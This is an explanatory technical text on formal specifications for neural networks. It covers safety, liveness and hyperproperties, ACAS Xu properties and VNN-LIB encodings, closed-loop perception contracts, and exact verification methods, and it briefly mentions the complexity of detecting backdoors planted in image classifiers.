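# Safety, liveness and monotonicity as specification properties for learned models: what each guarantees and how it is checked

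## What is being specified: networks, runs and checks

A formal specification of a learned model is a mathematically exact statement of how the model must behave, and for which inputs or in what environment. Because the statement is exact, a computer can try to prove that the model complies, look for a case where it does not, or watch for violations while the model runs. Safety properties require that something bad never happens (the car never hits the obstacle), liveness properties require that something good eventually happens (the robot reaches its charger), and monotonicity properties require that raising a given input never lowers the output (a higher income never hurts a loan application).

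The practice of proving that a program meets a specification comes from ordinary software. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small program for computing factorials always terminates and returns the right number. He proved a small fact about each instruction and combined these facts, and program proofs still look much like that, as Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. This method is hard to carry over to neural networks because mathematics defines the factorial but not recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi, which is why people train networks for those tasks. Specifications for learned models are therefore mostly partial. They fix some behaviour that the designers can write down and leave the rest to training data and tests.

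### A network as a function

A verifier treats a trained network as a function f from one list of numbers to another. In a feedforward network, values pass from the inputs to the outputs without looping back. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum z. Most verification methods assume that this function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

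Here is a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

For x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3 the two sums are 0.5 and 0.1. Both are positive, so y = 0.6. For x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.6 the sums are −0.4 and −0.2, so both units output zero and y = 0. Each unit is either on or off, and for any fixed on-off pattern the network is a linear formula. With both units on, y = 2x₁ − 1. Two units allow four patterns and n units allow up to 2ⁿ, and this growth causes most of the difficulty of verification.

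### Proofs, counterexamples and "unknown"

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the general verification problem as having three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property that the system must satisfy in that environment. The verifier returns yes, sometimes with a proof, or no, usually with a counterexample, which is a concrete case that violates the property. The environment model needs as much scrutiny as the system. For a car in city traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and a model loose enough to cover everything produces many failures that could never happen on a road.

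For a network taken by itself, the environment shrinks to a set of inputs. A precondition P describes that set, a postcondition Q describes acceptable outputs, and the specification reads:

for every x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, f(x)) holds.

The small network above satisfies the postcondition y ≤ 1 under the precondition that both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The proof has four cases. Depending on which units are on, y equals 2x₁ − 1, x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂ − 1 or 0, and none of these exceeds 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. With the stricter postcondition y ≤ 0.9, the property is false, and the input (1, 0) is a counterexample. The proof covers only inputs that meet the precondition. Without the precondition, the original property fails, because the input (2, 0) gives y = 3.

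Solvers usually search for a counterexample, an input x that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, as *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) describes. If an exhaustive search finds none, the property holds.

One much-studied network advises an aircraft how to steer around an intruder. It scores every possible action, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. Albarghouthi quotes a property whose precondition is that the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft is fast and the intruder is slow. The postcondition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. This is a good specification but a modest one, because it does not guarantee that the aircraft does nothing; another action could score lower. Albarghouthi and others in the field think specification is harder than verification, and examples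 like this support that view.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. A quick verifier might bound each unit of the small network separately, finding that h₁ and h₂ are each at most 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but loose, because no single input drives both units to 1. The verifier therefore returns "unknown" for the property y ≤ 1, so it is sound but incomplete. A program that always returned "unknown" would also be sound. The four-case argument is complete, but the work it requires can double with every unit added.

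Papers use "sound" and "complete" differently. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine, while *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses "complete" for verification that raises no false alarms.

A verifier that is sound in theory can also be unsound in practice. Complete methods often use large general-purpose solvers, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that these may contain heuristics that break soundness. Most verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, but deployed networks run on rounded machine arithmetic. Checking the rounded version is possible but, as Albarghouthi notes, generally takes more computation. Network size also limits verification in practice. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes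 anything beyond a few million neurons as still a challenge.

Testing takes less work than verification but gives a weaker result. A failed test disproves a claim as conclusively as a verifier's counterexample, but passed tests don't show that the claim holds for untested inputs. In the small network, the false claim y ≤ 0.9 fails on only about 5% of the permitted inputs, so twenty random tests would all pass about one time in three. Images are much harder to cover by testing because there are so many possible inputs. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) counts the possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels as 256 to the power 1,800,000, a number with more than four million digits. The paper uses falsification, a form of testing in which the specification guides the search towards likely failures, but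 a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that the specification holds.

Runtime monitoring checks only the run in progress. It can catch a breach that no one foresaw, and it needs no analysis of the network's weights, but it is limited to quantities that the system can measure. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) encounter this limit with driving in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. A car's computer has only an estimate of the distance ahead, and that estimate may itself be wrong.

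### Where the network sits, and what counts as a run

A trace is the sequence of states, or of inputs and outputs, that one run produces. Its contents depend on the network's task.

A network that approves or rejects a loan application makes a single decision, so its run has one step and its trace is the pair (x, f(x)). Nothing can happen "eventually" in such a run, but a requirement can still span several runs. If applicant A earns more than applicant B and is otherwise identical, then approving B should mean approving A. No single trace can show whether the network satisfies this requirement. Properties that require comparing runs are called hyperproperties.

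Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, contrast the loan network with networks that work inside a larger machine. In a car with automatic emergency braking, a camera takes a picture, a perception network detects objects in it, a controller sets the brakes, the car moves, and the camera takes a new picture from the new position. This is a closed loop. Miao and colleagues write one step of such a system as

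x(t+1) = F(x(t), g(h(x(t), e))),

where x(t) is the physical state at time t (positions, speeds), e stands for conditions such as fog or low sun, h is the camera together with the perception network, g is the controller and F is the physics of the car. The trace is x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on. It is a list of physical states and need not contain a single image. The perception network on its own has a quite different trace, made up of pictures and the labels it gave them.

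Some systems merge perception and control into one network that maps sensor data directly to steering. Nvidia built an experimental car of this type. The vehicle's trace stays the same, but there is no intermediate label or distance estimate to inspect.

Other networks carry state of their own. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a set of internal numbers at each step. For an input of n words, a verifier can unroll it into n linked copies and treat the result as an ordinary feedforward network. A language model generating text is harder to handle, because each word it produces becomes part of its next input, and the run ends only when the model outputs a stop marker or reaches a limit. The trace is the growing text. Unrolling such a model fifty steps covers only runs of up to fifty steps.

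Seshia and colleagues list another use, in which a network learns to do a conventional program's job, such as sorting a list. A complete functional specification is available for this use, as it was for Turing's factorial program.

### Specifying the car instead of the pedestrian

Suppose a network must recognise pedestrians. The postcondition, that the output is "pedestrian", is easy to write. The precondition would have to be a formula that is true of exactly the pixel grids that show a pedestrian. Such a formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary. Seshia (2021) asks "How do you specify 'a car'?" to raise the same difficulty in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*.

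Researchers often fall back on robustness. They take a picture that a person has labelled and require the network to give the same label to every picture that differs from it by at most, say, 0.1 in the brightness of each pixel. This requirement is exact and checkable, but it covers only pictures that are nearly identical to the labelled ones. If a labelled picture shows a pedestrian, a picture of the same pedestrian turned sideways usually differs by more than the limit, so the requirement doesn't cover it.

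The requirement on the whole vehicle has no such problem. Seshia and colleagues write it in one line:

G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

G means "at every moment", AV is the autonomous vehicle, and the formula requires that while the vehicle moves, its distance from any object in the environment exceeds a fixed minimum Δ. Every term in the formula is a position, a distance or a number, not a pixel or a label. Regulators write requirements at this level too. The American rule on emergency braking, as summarized in FleetOwner's *NHTSA finalizes new safety rule*, requires cars to stop and avoid contact with a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour. Manufacturers decide how the car detects that vehicle. The rule has proved harder to meet than to write. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator proposed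 moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, saying that the technology had progressed less than expected.

A requirement on the network alone doesn't capture the vehicle's requirement, because the effect of a network's error depends on the rest of the system. Dreossi and colleagues showed this with a simulated braking system in which radar measures distances up to 30 metres and an image classifier alerts the brakes to anything farther away. They first worked out which starting speeds and distances lead to a collision with a stationary car if the classifier is always right, and which do if it is always wrong. The classifier can affect the outcome only where these results differ, so they searched that region for images that the network AlexNet misclassified. When the car started at 25 miles per hour and 40 metres away, a missed detection led to a crash, but at the same speed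 from 45 metres it did no harm. Another network, Inception-v3, failed to detect a car less than 5 metres ahead, but this made no difference because the radar had already detected it.

Whether an error matters depends on the speed, the distance, the brakes and the radar, none of which is an input to the classifier. A requirement on the classifier alone therefore cannot distinguish a fatal miss from an irrelevant one. Seshia and colleagues derive constraints on the network's inputs from the vehicle's requirement, but they regard these as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network.

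Average error rates lose the same information. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) models a car that must stop beside a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. Its classifier recognises a pedestrian in 10 looks out of 15. A car limited to the lowest speed can stop within one step, so only the last look counts and it stops correctly with probability 10/15, or about 0.67. With the same classifier, a car that starts at the top speed has to keep slowing down for nine steps and then recognise the pedestrian on the tenth, which has probability (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.09. (The paper prints 0.895, apparently a slipped decimal point.) Tuning the classifier to miss fewer pedestrians does not solve the problem, because the car then stops more often when no pedestrian is there.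 The model also treats each look as independent, which is probably optimistic, because fog that hides a pedestrian in one frame is likely to hide them in the next.

Engineers can give the network its own requirement while still accounting for the whole car. Pacti, a tool for reasoning about components through their assumptions and guarantees, can help turn a system-level formula into bounds on a detector's error rates, which engineers then check on a test set. *Pacti* (2023) presents these bounds as a specification for the perception team. The specification covers only average behaviour, and it holds only for the controller used to calculate the bounds.

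A perception contract is a stricter specification. For each true state x of the car, it defines a set M(x) of outputs that the perception network may give. Conformance requires the network's output to lie in M(x) for every relevant state and in all weather and lighting conditions. Correctness requires that, from any state in a chosen safe region, the controller's response to any output in M(x) keeps the car in that region at the next step. If both conditions hold, a car that starts in the region never leaves it.

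The correctness half involves only the controller and the physics, and ordinary program analysis can prove it. Conformance has the same problem as before, because it relates the true state of the world to the network's estimate of that state from an image, and nobody has a formula for the image. Engineers check it on data instead. Miao and colleagues used a learned version of such a contract to correct perception errors while a simulated car was driving. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios where the uncorrected cruise control had violated its safety requirement. They attributed the other 12 to failures of conformance.

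## Sorting a requirement into its kind

Requirements on learned models differ in what it takes to catch a violation. The log of one drive can show that a car came too close to an object, but it takes two applications to show that a loan network penalises higher incomes. These differences determine which methods can prove a requirement and how much a passed test is worth, so it pays to sort a requirement before trying to check it. Four questions are usually enough:

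1. Would one finite run prove a violation, whatever came afterwards? If this holds for every possible violation, the requirement is a safety property.
2. Can every finite run still continue in a way that meets the requirement? Then it is a liveness property. A requirement that judges each run by itself but is neither safety nor liveness is a mixture, and splitting it makes it easier to check.
3. Does a verdict require comparing two runs? Then the requirement is a hyperproperty, and usually a 2-safety property.
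4. Does it concern a probability or an average over many runs? Then it is generally a hyperproperty that a handful of runs cannot settle.

The questions about a single run apply only to requirements that a single run can satisfy or violate. A requirement of equal approval rates for men and women, for example, concerns many applications together, so no single application can violate it.

### Two words and their definitions

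*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the distinction between safety and liveness for programs in which several processes run at once. Ten years earlier, Robert Floyd had shown how to prove that an ordinary program never stops with a wrong answer (partial correctness) and that it does stop (termination). Few multiprocess programs are supposed to stop, so Lamport generalised partial correctness to safety and termination to liveness. In the paper's first example, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them and another process takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages in the buffer always stays between zero and b. A program that did nothing would satisfy it, so liveness has to be specified separately.

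*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) later gave exact definitions of safety and liveness. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A property P is a set of such sequences.

Safety: for every run σ outside P there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ is outside P.

Liveness: for every finite run α there is a β such that αβ is in P.

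Here σᵢ is the first i states of σ, β is any infinite sequence of states, and αβ is α followed by β. Every violation of a safety property happens at some identifiable point, and no later states can repair it. If the property is a liveness property, every finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies it.

The continuation β may be any sequence of states, including one that the actual system could never produce. "The robot eventually reaches its charger" is therefore a liveness property even if the robot's battery is dead, because the classification depends only on the requirement. No finite run can refute a liveness claim by itself, but a finite run combined with knowledge of how a particular system works can, because that knowledge can rule out continuations. For example, if a deterministic robot in fixed surroundings returns to exactly the same state without having reached the charger,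 it will repeat the same loop forever.

Liveness properties also differ in whether a finite run can confirm them. One visit to the charger confirms that the robot eventually reaches it. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) uses the term co-safety for properties that a finite run can always confirm when they hold. No finite run can confirm or refute "the robot returns to its charger infinitely often."

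Alpern and Schneider credit Gordon Plotkin with a geometric reading of these definitions. Two runs are close if they agree for a long time before they differ. A safety property is then a closed set, meaning it contains every run that its members come arbitrarily close to. A liveness property is a dense set, meaning its members come arbitrarily close to every possible run. The only set that is both closed and dense is the set of all runs, so a requirement that forbids at least one run cannot be both a safety property and a liveness property.

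### Splitting a mixed requirement

Many natural requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. One example is "avoid the obstacle until the goal is reached", where reaching the goal is compulsory. A robot that hits the obstacle first violates the requirement at the moment of collision. A robot that wanders forever without hitting the obstacle or reaching the goal also violates it, but at every moment it could still have complied.

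Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property P is the intersection of a safety property C and a liveness property L. C is the set of runs whose every finite beginning has some continuation in P. L contains all the runs in P and all the runs outside C.

- C is a safety property. A run outside C has a finite beginning with no continuation in P, and every other run with that beginning is outside C for the same reason.
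- L is a liveness property. If a finite run has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside C and therefore in L.
- The runs in both C and L are exactly those in P. Every run in P is in C, and the only runs that L adds to P are outside C.

In *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, Manolios and Trefler (2003) call C the closure of P and extend the theorem from single sequences to trees of possible futures.

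For the robot, C is the requirement that it never touches the obstacle before it has reached the goal, and L is the requirement that it eventually reaches the goal or touches the obstacle. Someone splitting the original requirement by hand would replace L with "the robot eventually reaches the goal". Either version combined with C gives the original requirement, so the liveness half is partly a matter of choice. The handwritten version is better because it makes sense on its own, whereas a collision would satisfy L. Neither half forbids a collision after the robot has reached the goal, so if that matters, the specification needs another requirement.

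Researchers drew the boundary between safety and liveness in different places. In the same year, Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck classed "p until q" as liveness. Alpern and Schneider objected that a failure of p before q is a bad thing that no later event can repair. Plotkin was unhappy with Alpern and Schneider's definition because two liveness properties together need not make a liveness property. Suppose a robot must eventually settle at its charger for good, and must also eventually settle at the loading bay for good. Each requirement is liveness because any finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies it, but no run can satisfy both. A list of liveness requirements therefore needs a check for conflicts, even if each requirement can be satisfied on its own.

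The main practical reason to split a requirement into a safety part and a liveness part is that the two need different proofs. This was folklore until Alpern and Schneider proved it in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986; journal version 1987) for properties that a deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise. Such an automaton is a finite state machine that reads an infinite run and accepts the run if the machine keeps returning to accepting states. An invariance argument is enough to prove a safety property. It uses a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad thing. A liveness property also needs a well-foundedness argument, which shows that some quantity keeps falling until the good thing happens and cannot fall forever.

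Suppose a robot starts in cell 3 of a corridor, with an obstacle in cell 0 and the goal in cell 10, and its controller moves it up one cell at each step until it arrives. The condition "the robot is in cell 3 or higher" is an invariant because it holds at the start and every step preserves it, so the robot never touches the obstacle. The robot must arrive because its distance to the goal starts at 7 and falls by one at each step, and a whole number cannot keep falling without going below zero. This proof also relies on an invariant, that the robot never overshoots cell 10, which keeps the distance from going below zero.

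An automaton for a liveness property can contain loops that avoid every accepting state, and the falling quantity shows that a run must leave them. A safety property can be expressed by an automaton without such loops, so its proof doesn't need that quantity.

### Deadlines, single passes and the everyday word

"Reach the charger within 20 steps" is a safety property, even though it requires something good to happen, as liveness does. A run of 20 steps without a visit to the charger violates it, and no later visit can repair the violation. The same reasoning makes any bounded liveness property a safety property. An invariance argument can prove the charger requirement once the state includes a step counter.

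A tester who mistakes a deadline for a liveness property may conclude that no test could refute it, when a single run of 20 steps might do so. The opposite mistake is to prove only that something eventually happens and assume that this is enough. A robot that arrives after a million steps satisfies "eventually" but may be useless.

Another common mistake is to ask for liveness from a single pass of a feedforward network. Such a network computes a fixed number of layers and stops, so "the network eventually gives an answer" is true of every feedforward network. "The network eventually outputs 'brake'" means only that it outputs "brake", which is an ordinary postcondition. Under Alpern and Schneider's convention, the run consists of the input followed by the same output forever, so the first output determines whether the run meets the requirement. Other conventions classify some properties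 differently. *A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for the Analysis of Finite-Trace Properties* (2025) admits both finite and infinite traces, and under its convention the set of all finite traces is both a safety and a liveness property. It therefore helps to define a run before classifying a requirement.

Liveness is relevant when a network acts repeatedly, as in a closed loop. It is also relevant when a language model generates text until it produces a stop marker, because the model might never produce one. If the software cuts the text off after 4,000 words, a requirement that the model produce the marker before the cut-off is a deadline, and therefore a safety property.

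The word "safety" can mislead, because the formal term does not refer to harm. A breach of the safety property "no two entries in the log have the same number" might hurt nobody, whereas a breach of the liveness property "every emergency call eventually gets an answer" could kill someone. A system can also satisfy some safety properties by doing nothing, as a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the requirement to keep its distance while moving. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes robustness to small changes in a given input as perhaps the most famous safety property of neural networks. A network can have this property for a picture of a pedestrian even if it labels the pedestrian a lamp post, as long as it gives the same label after every small change to the picture.

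Recent work on AI agents uses "safety" in both its formal and everyday senses. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) keeps to the formal sense. Its example of safety is that an agent never holds two conflicting commitments, and its example of liveness is that the agent eventually responds to every high-priority request. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) defines safety as never entering "globally invalid or harmful states". This has the form of a safety property, but it becomes a specification only when someone defines exactly which states are harmful. The same paper uses "fairness" to mean that every task an agent delegates eventually ends in a result or a failure. This is a liveness property, unrelated to treating people equally, and it would become a safety property if each task had a fixed time limit.

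### Requirements that compare runs

A trace property sorts individual runs into allowed and forbidden. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) represent a system by the set of all its runs and define a hyperproperty, which sorts whole systems into allowed and forbidden. Their motivating cases come from computer security, such as noninterference, which requires that secret inputs make no difference to what an ordinary user observes. One run cannot show a leak, because finding one depends on what the user would have seen if the secret had been different.

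Every violation of a 2-safety property shows in a pair of finite runs, and no further runs can repair it. For example, suppose the output of the small network from the previous section, y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), must never fall when x₂ rises and x₁ stays the same. The input (0.8, 0) gives y = 0.8, and the input (0.8, 0.3) gives y = 0.6. Neither output is wrong by itself, but together they violate the requirement.

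Clarkson and Schneider generalise this to k-safety, where showing a violation may take up to k runs. They imagine a system that splits a secret into k shares and may output one share per run. It takes k runs to refute the requirement that the system never reveals all the shares across its runs.

Their paper also proves that a k-safety property of one system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. Security researchers had already used the two-copy version, called self-composition. For a network, the method is to build two copies, relate their inputs in a precondition, and compare their outputs in the postcondition. In the example, the precondition is x₁ = x₁′ and x₂ ≤ x₂′, and the postcondition is y ≤ y′. An ordinary verifier can then search for a counterexample, which is a pair of inputs to the original network.

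Seshia and colleagues conclude that 2-safety properties are in theory not much harder to verify than ordinary ones. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) supports this for ReLU networks. Monotonicity and noninterference are both co-NP-complete, meaning that in the worst case they are as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Checking that the output stays within given bounds is in the same class. Problems in the same class can still take different amounts of work. Doubling a network squares the number of possible on-off patterns, so the small network has up to four and its doubled version up to sixteen.

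*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that VNN-LIB, the usual file format for network specifications, cannot express hyperproperties without special tooling, so someone has to build the doubled network first. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) attributes this limitation to the format having been designed with local robustness in mind.

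Requirements about averages and probabilities behave differently from 2-safety. Clarkson and Schneider consider a one-second limit on a service's mean response time over all its runs. However slow the runs observed so far, enough quick ones could still bring the mean down, so no finite collection of runs refutes the requirement. They call this hyperliveness, the counterpart of liveness for sets of runs. A limit on the longest response in each run is safety, because one slow response breaks it. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) finds a similar division within a single numerical property, with the maximum response time in the safety part and the average in the liveness part. If an engineer can accept a limit on every response instead of on the average, the requirement becomes much easier to test.

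Another reason to prefer pairwise requirements, where they suffice, is that they still hold when a system is restricted to some of its runs. Clarkson and Schneider prove this for all safety hyperproperties. If a loan network is monotone in income over all applicants, it is monotone over the applicants at one branch. Equal approval rates need not carry over in this way, since two groups of applicants can have the same rate nationwide but very different rates at every branch.

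### The list for neural networks

Seshia and colleagues sorted the requirements that researchers had placed on neural networks up to 2018. The table follows their classification except for fairness, which they treat as probabilistic throughout. Later work allows a finer division.

| Requirement | Formal kind | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output relation: if P(x), then Q(x, f(x)) | Safety | One input |
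| Local robustness around a given input | Safety | One nearby input with the wrong output |
| Global robustness | 2-safety | Two nearby inputs with dissimilar outputs |
| Semantic invariance | 2-safety | Two equivalent inputs with different outputs |
| Monotonicity | 2-safety | A higher input with a lower output than its partner |
| Fairness between similar individuals | 2-safety | Two similar people with different outcomes |
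| Fairness between groups | Probabilistic hyperproperty | Statistical evidence from many decisions |
| Assumption about the input distribution | Probabilistic hyperproperty | Statistical evidence from many inputs |
| Coverage by one test | Trace property | The record of that test |
| Coverage by a whole test suite | Hyperproperty | The tally for the finished suite |
| Temporal: "never", or a deadline | Safety | One finite run |
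| Temporal: "eventually", with no deadline | Liveness | An infinite run, such as a loop that misses the goal |

Robustness can be either of two kinds of property, depending on whether the reference picture is fixed. Local robustness fixes one picture and its label, whether computed or supplied, so each altered picture can pass or fail on its own. Global robustness lets both pictures vary, so they have to be checked as a pair. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same distinction, classifying local robustness as a safety property and global robustness as a hyperproperty.

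Taken literally, global robustness of labels is nearly impossible to satisfy. If a picture that the network labels "car" is changed in tiny steps into one that it labels "bus", the label must change at some step, and the pictures just before and after that step are a counterexample. If every such intermediate picture counts as an input, only a network that gives everything the same label can comply. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) therefore uses a weaker version, which requires a similar input to receive the same label only if the network is highly confident about the first. This is still a 2-safety property, but a useful network could satisfy it.

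Semantic invariance groups inputs into classes by meaning rather than numerical closeness, and requires the output to be constant within each class. For a network that detects cars, one class might contain all the shifted and rescaled versions of a scene. The hard part is writing down the classes, which differ between applications.

Fairness requirements fall into several formal kinds. Demographic parity requires the probability of an outcome, such as approval, to be the same for every value of a sensitive attribute, so a single decision cannot refute it. Individual fairness requires similar outcomes for similar people, and two similar people with dissimilar outcomes are enough to refute it. Counterfactual fairness compares a person's outcome with the one they would have had with a different sensitive attribute. Wurm's version changes only that input, so it is also a 2-safety property. This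 is a simplification, because versions based on causal models can also adjust other inputs that the attribute would have influenced.

Exact comparisons of this sort can be too strict. Wurm points out that if the training data contain any correlation with the secret input, the trained network will depend on that input at least slightly, and so will violate noninterference by a margin too small to matter. People usually want the output not to depend appreciably on the secret, which means someone has to set a numerical limit on the dependence.

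Many guarantees about machine learning hold only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Such distributional assumptions describe the network's surroundings, so they belong in the specification's precondition. Coverage is a property of the test suite. A single run shows whether one test activated a particular unit, but whether the suite activated enough units depends on all the tests, and adding more can fix a shortfall.

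### Newer ways of sorting

Cordeiro and colleagues divide network properties into three categories by where they come from. Geometric properties, such as local robustness, concern inputs near the data. Domain-specific properties depend on what the inputs mean. For example, the aircraft network should not report "clear of conflict" if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The third category, "hyper-properties", covers guarantees for any input, however far from the data.

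This use of the word is looser than Clarkson and Schneider's, and a reader who confuses the two will choose the wrong tool. The claim that the small network's output never exceeds 1 covers every input between 0 and 1, but it is an ordinary safety property because each input can be checked alone. Global equivalence, one of Cordeiro and colleagues' examples, requires two networks to give similar outputs on every input. It is also an ordinary safety property if the two networks are run side by side as one system, because a single shared input can refute it. The division helps decide which inputs to cover, but it doesn't show how many runs are needed to refute a requirement.

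Wurm sorts requirements by logical form, which adds a kind that the 2018 list lacks. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that an attacker plants through the training data, for example a small patch that makes the network give the attacker's chosen label to any picture carrying it. A network has such a backdoor if there is a patch such that, for all pictures, the patch produces that label. A pair of runs cannot establish this. Even if a known patch works on a thousand pictures, it might fail on the next, so a proof must cover all pictures. Wurm shows that detecting such patches, when their pixels come from a finite set of values, is one level harder than certifying robustness in the standard hierarchy of problem difficulty. Unless that hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt, a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier cannot decide in general whether such a patch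 exists.

The other new distinction is whether only the inputs vary or the network's weights vary too. A specification might require correct behaviour even if radiation or an attack alters the stored weights within known limits. The equations for each on-off pattern are linear when the weights are fixed, but they contain products of unknowns when the weights also vary. Wurm proves that verification then becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for networks whose units output their sums unchanged, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed.

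## Proving a safety property of a single network

The simplest safety properties of a learned model concern one network and one input at a time. Researchers have long tested their proof methods on the same small networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. These include the aircraft network mentioned earlier.

### From a requirement to a file

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs: the distance ρ in feet to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft in feet per second. Both angles are in radians. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The aircraft takes the advisory with the lowest score.

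There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 weights.

MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists ten standard properties. Under property 3, a network must not advise clear of conflict when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching:

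for every input with 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, some other advisory scores lower than clear of conflict.

A ψ close to π means that the intruder is flying in the opposite direction, and a θ within 0.06 of zero puts it within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. The general limits on the inputs cap both speeds at 1,200. (MathWorks reverses the sign of every score so that the highest one wins. Anyone comparing its version with the original has to turn the inequalities round.)

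The verifier receives the negation of this requirement. The usual file format, VNN-LIB 1.0, describes a counterexample, and the verifier searches for an input that fits the description. Here are the main lines for property 3:

```
(declare-const X_3 Real)    ; own speed, rescaled
(declare-const Y_0 Real)    ; score of "clear of conflict"
...
(assert (>= X_3 0.3))       ; 980 feet per second
(assert (<= X_3 0.5))       ; 1,200 feet per second
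...
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

The first assertions restrict the inputs to the region, and the last four require "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score. If some input satisfies every assertion, the verifier returns "sat" (satisfiable) and the network violates the property. If no input does, it returns "unsat", which is easy to misread as a failure but means that the property holds.

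Some properties can be violated in several ways, and the negation must cover all of them. Property 5 requires the network to advise strong right. It fails if any of the other four advisories scores lower, so its file joins these four cases with "or".

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the weaknesses of VNN-LIB 1.0. It had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser, so each tool accepted a slightly different language. It also could not express some ordinary requirements, such as a linear condition that mixes inputs and outputs. Benchmark designers worked around this by changing the network. For one aircraft-taxiing controller, they added a connection that copies the inputs into the output layer, where the VNN-LIB file could refer to them. Version 2.0, released in 2026, removes several of these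 limits.

MathWorks uses a similar method for property 3. It adds a few units that compute the highest of the other four reversed scores, using the identity max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). The enlarged network has only two outputs, "clear of conflict" and "anything else", so a standard robustness checker can test whether the second is always higher.

### Solving the problem exactly

A smaller network makes the methods easier to follow. It has two inputs between 0 and 1:

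h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The property is y ≥ −0.5.

One approach translates the network into constraints for a general-purpose solver without losing any information. The sums are already linear, so only the ReLU units need work. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logic with arithmetic, can treat the second unit as a choice: either x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, or x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 and h₂ = 0. A mixed-integer solver makes the same choice with a variable d that must be 0 or 1. Writing z for x₁ − x₂, which lies between −1 and 1, the constraints are

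h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z, h₂ ≤ d, h₂ ≤ z + 1 − d.

The constraints force h₂ = z when d = 1 and h₂ = 0 when d = 0. The solver then minimizes y and finds a minimum of 0, so the property holds with a margin.

Once each ReLU unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and a linear program can check the property. The difficulty is the number of combinations. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) show in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* that many of them never occur. They trained a network with two inputs and one layer of 20 units. Twenty units allow more than a million on-off patterns, but the square of permitted inputs contained only 91 regions, each with its own pattern. Their method moves from each region to its neighbours and checks the linear formula in every one. It can stop early if it finds a violation, but it has to visit every region to prove the property.

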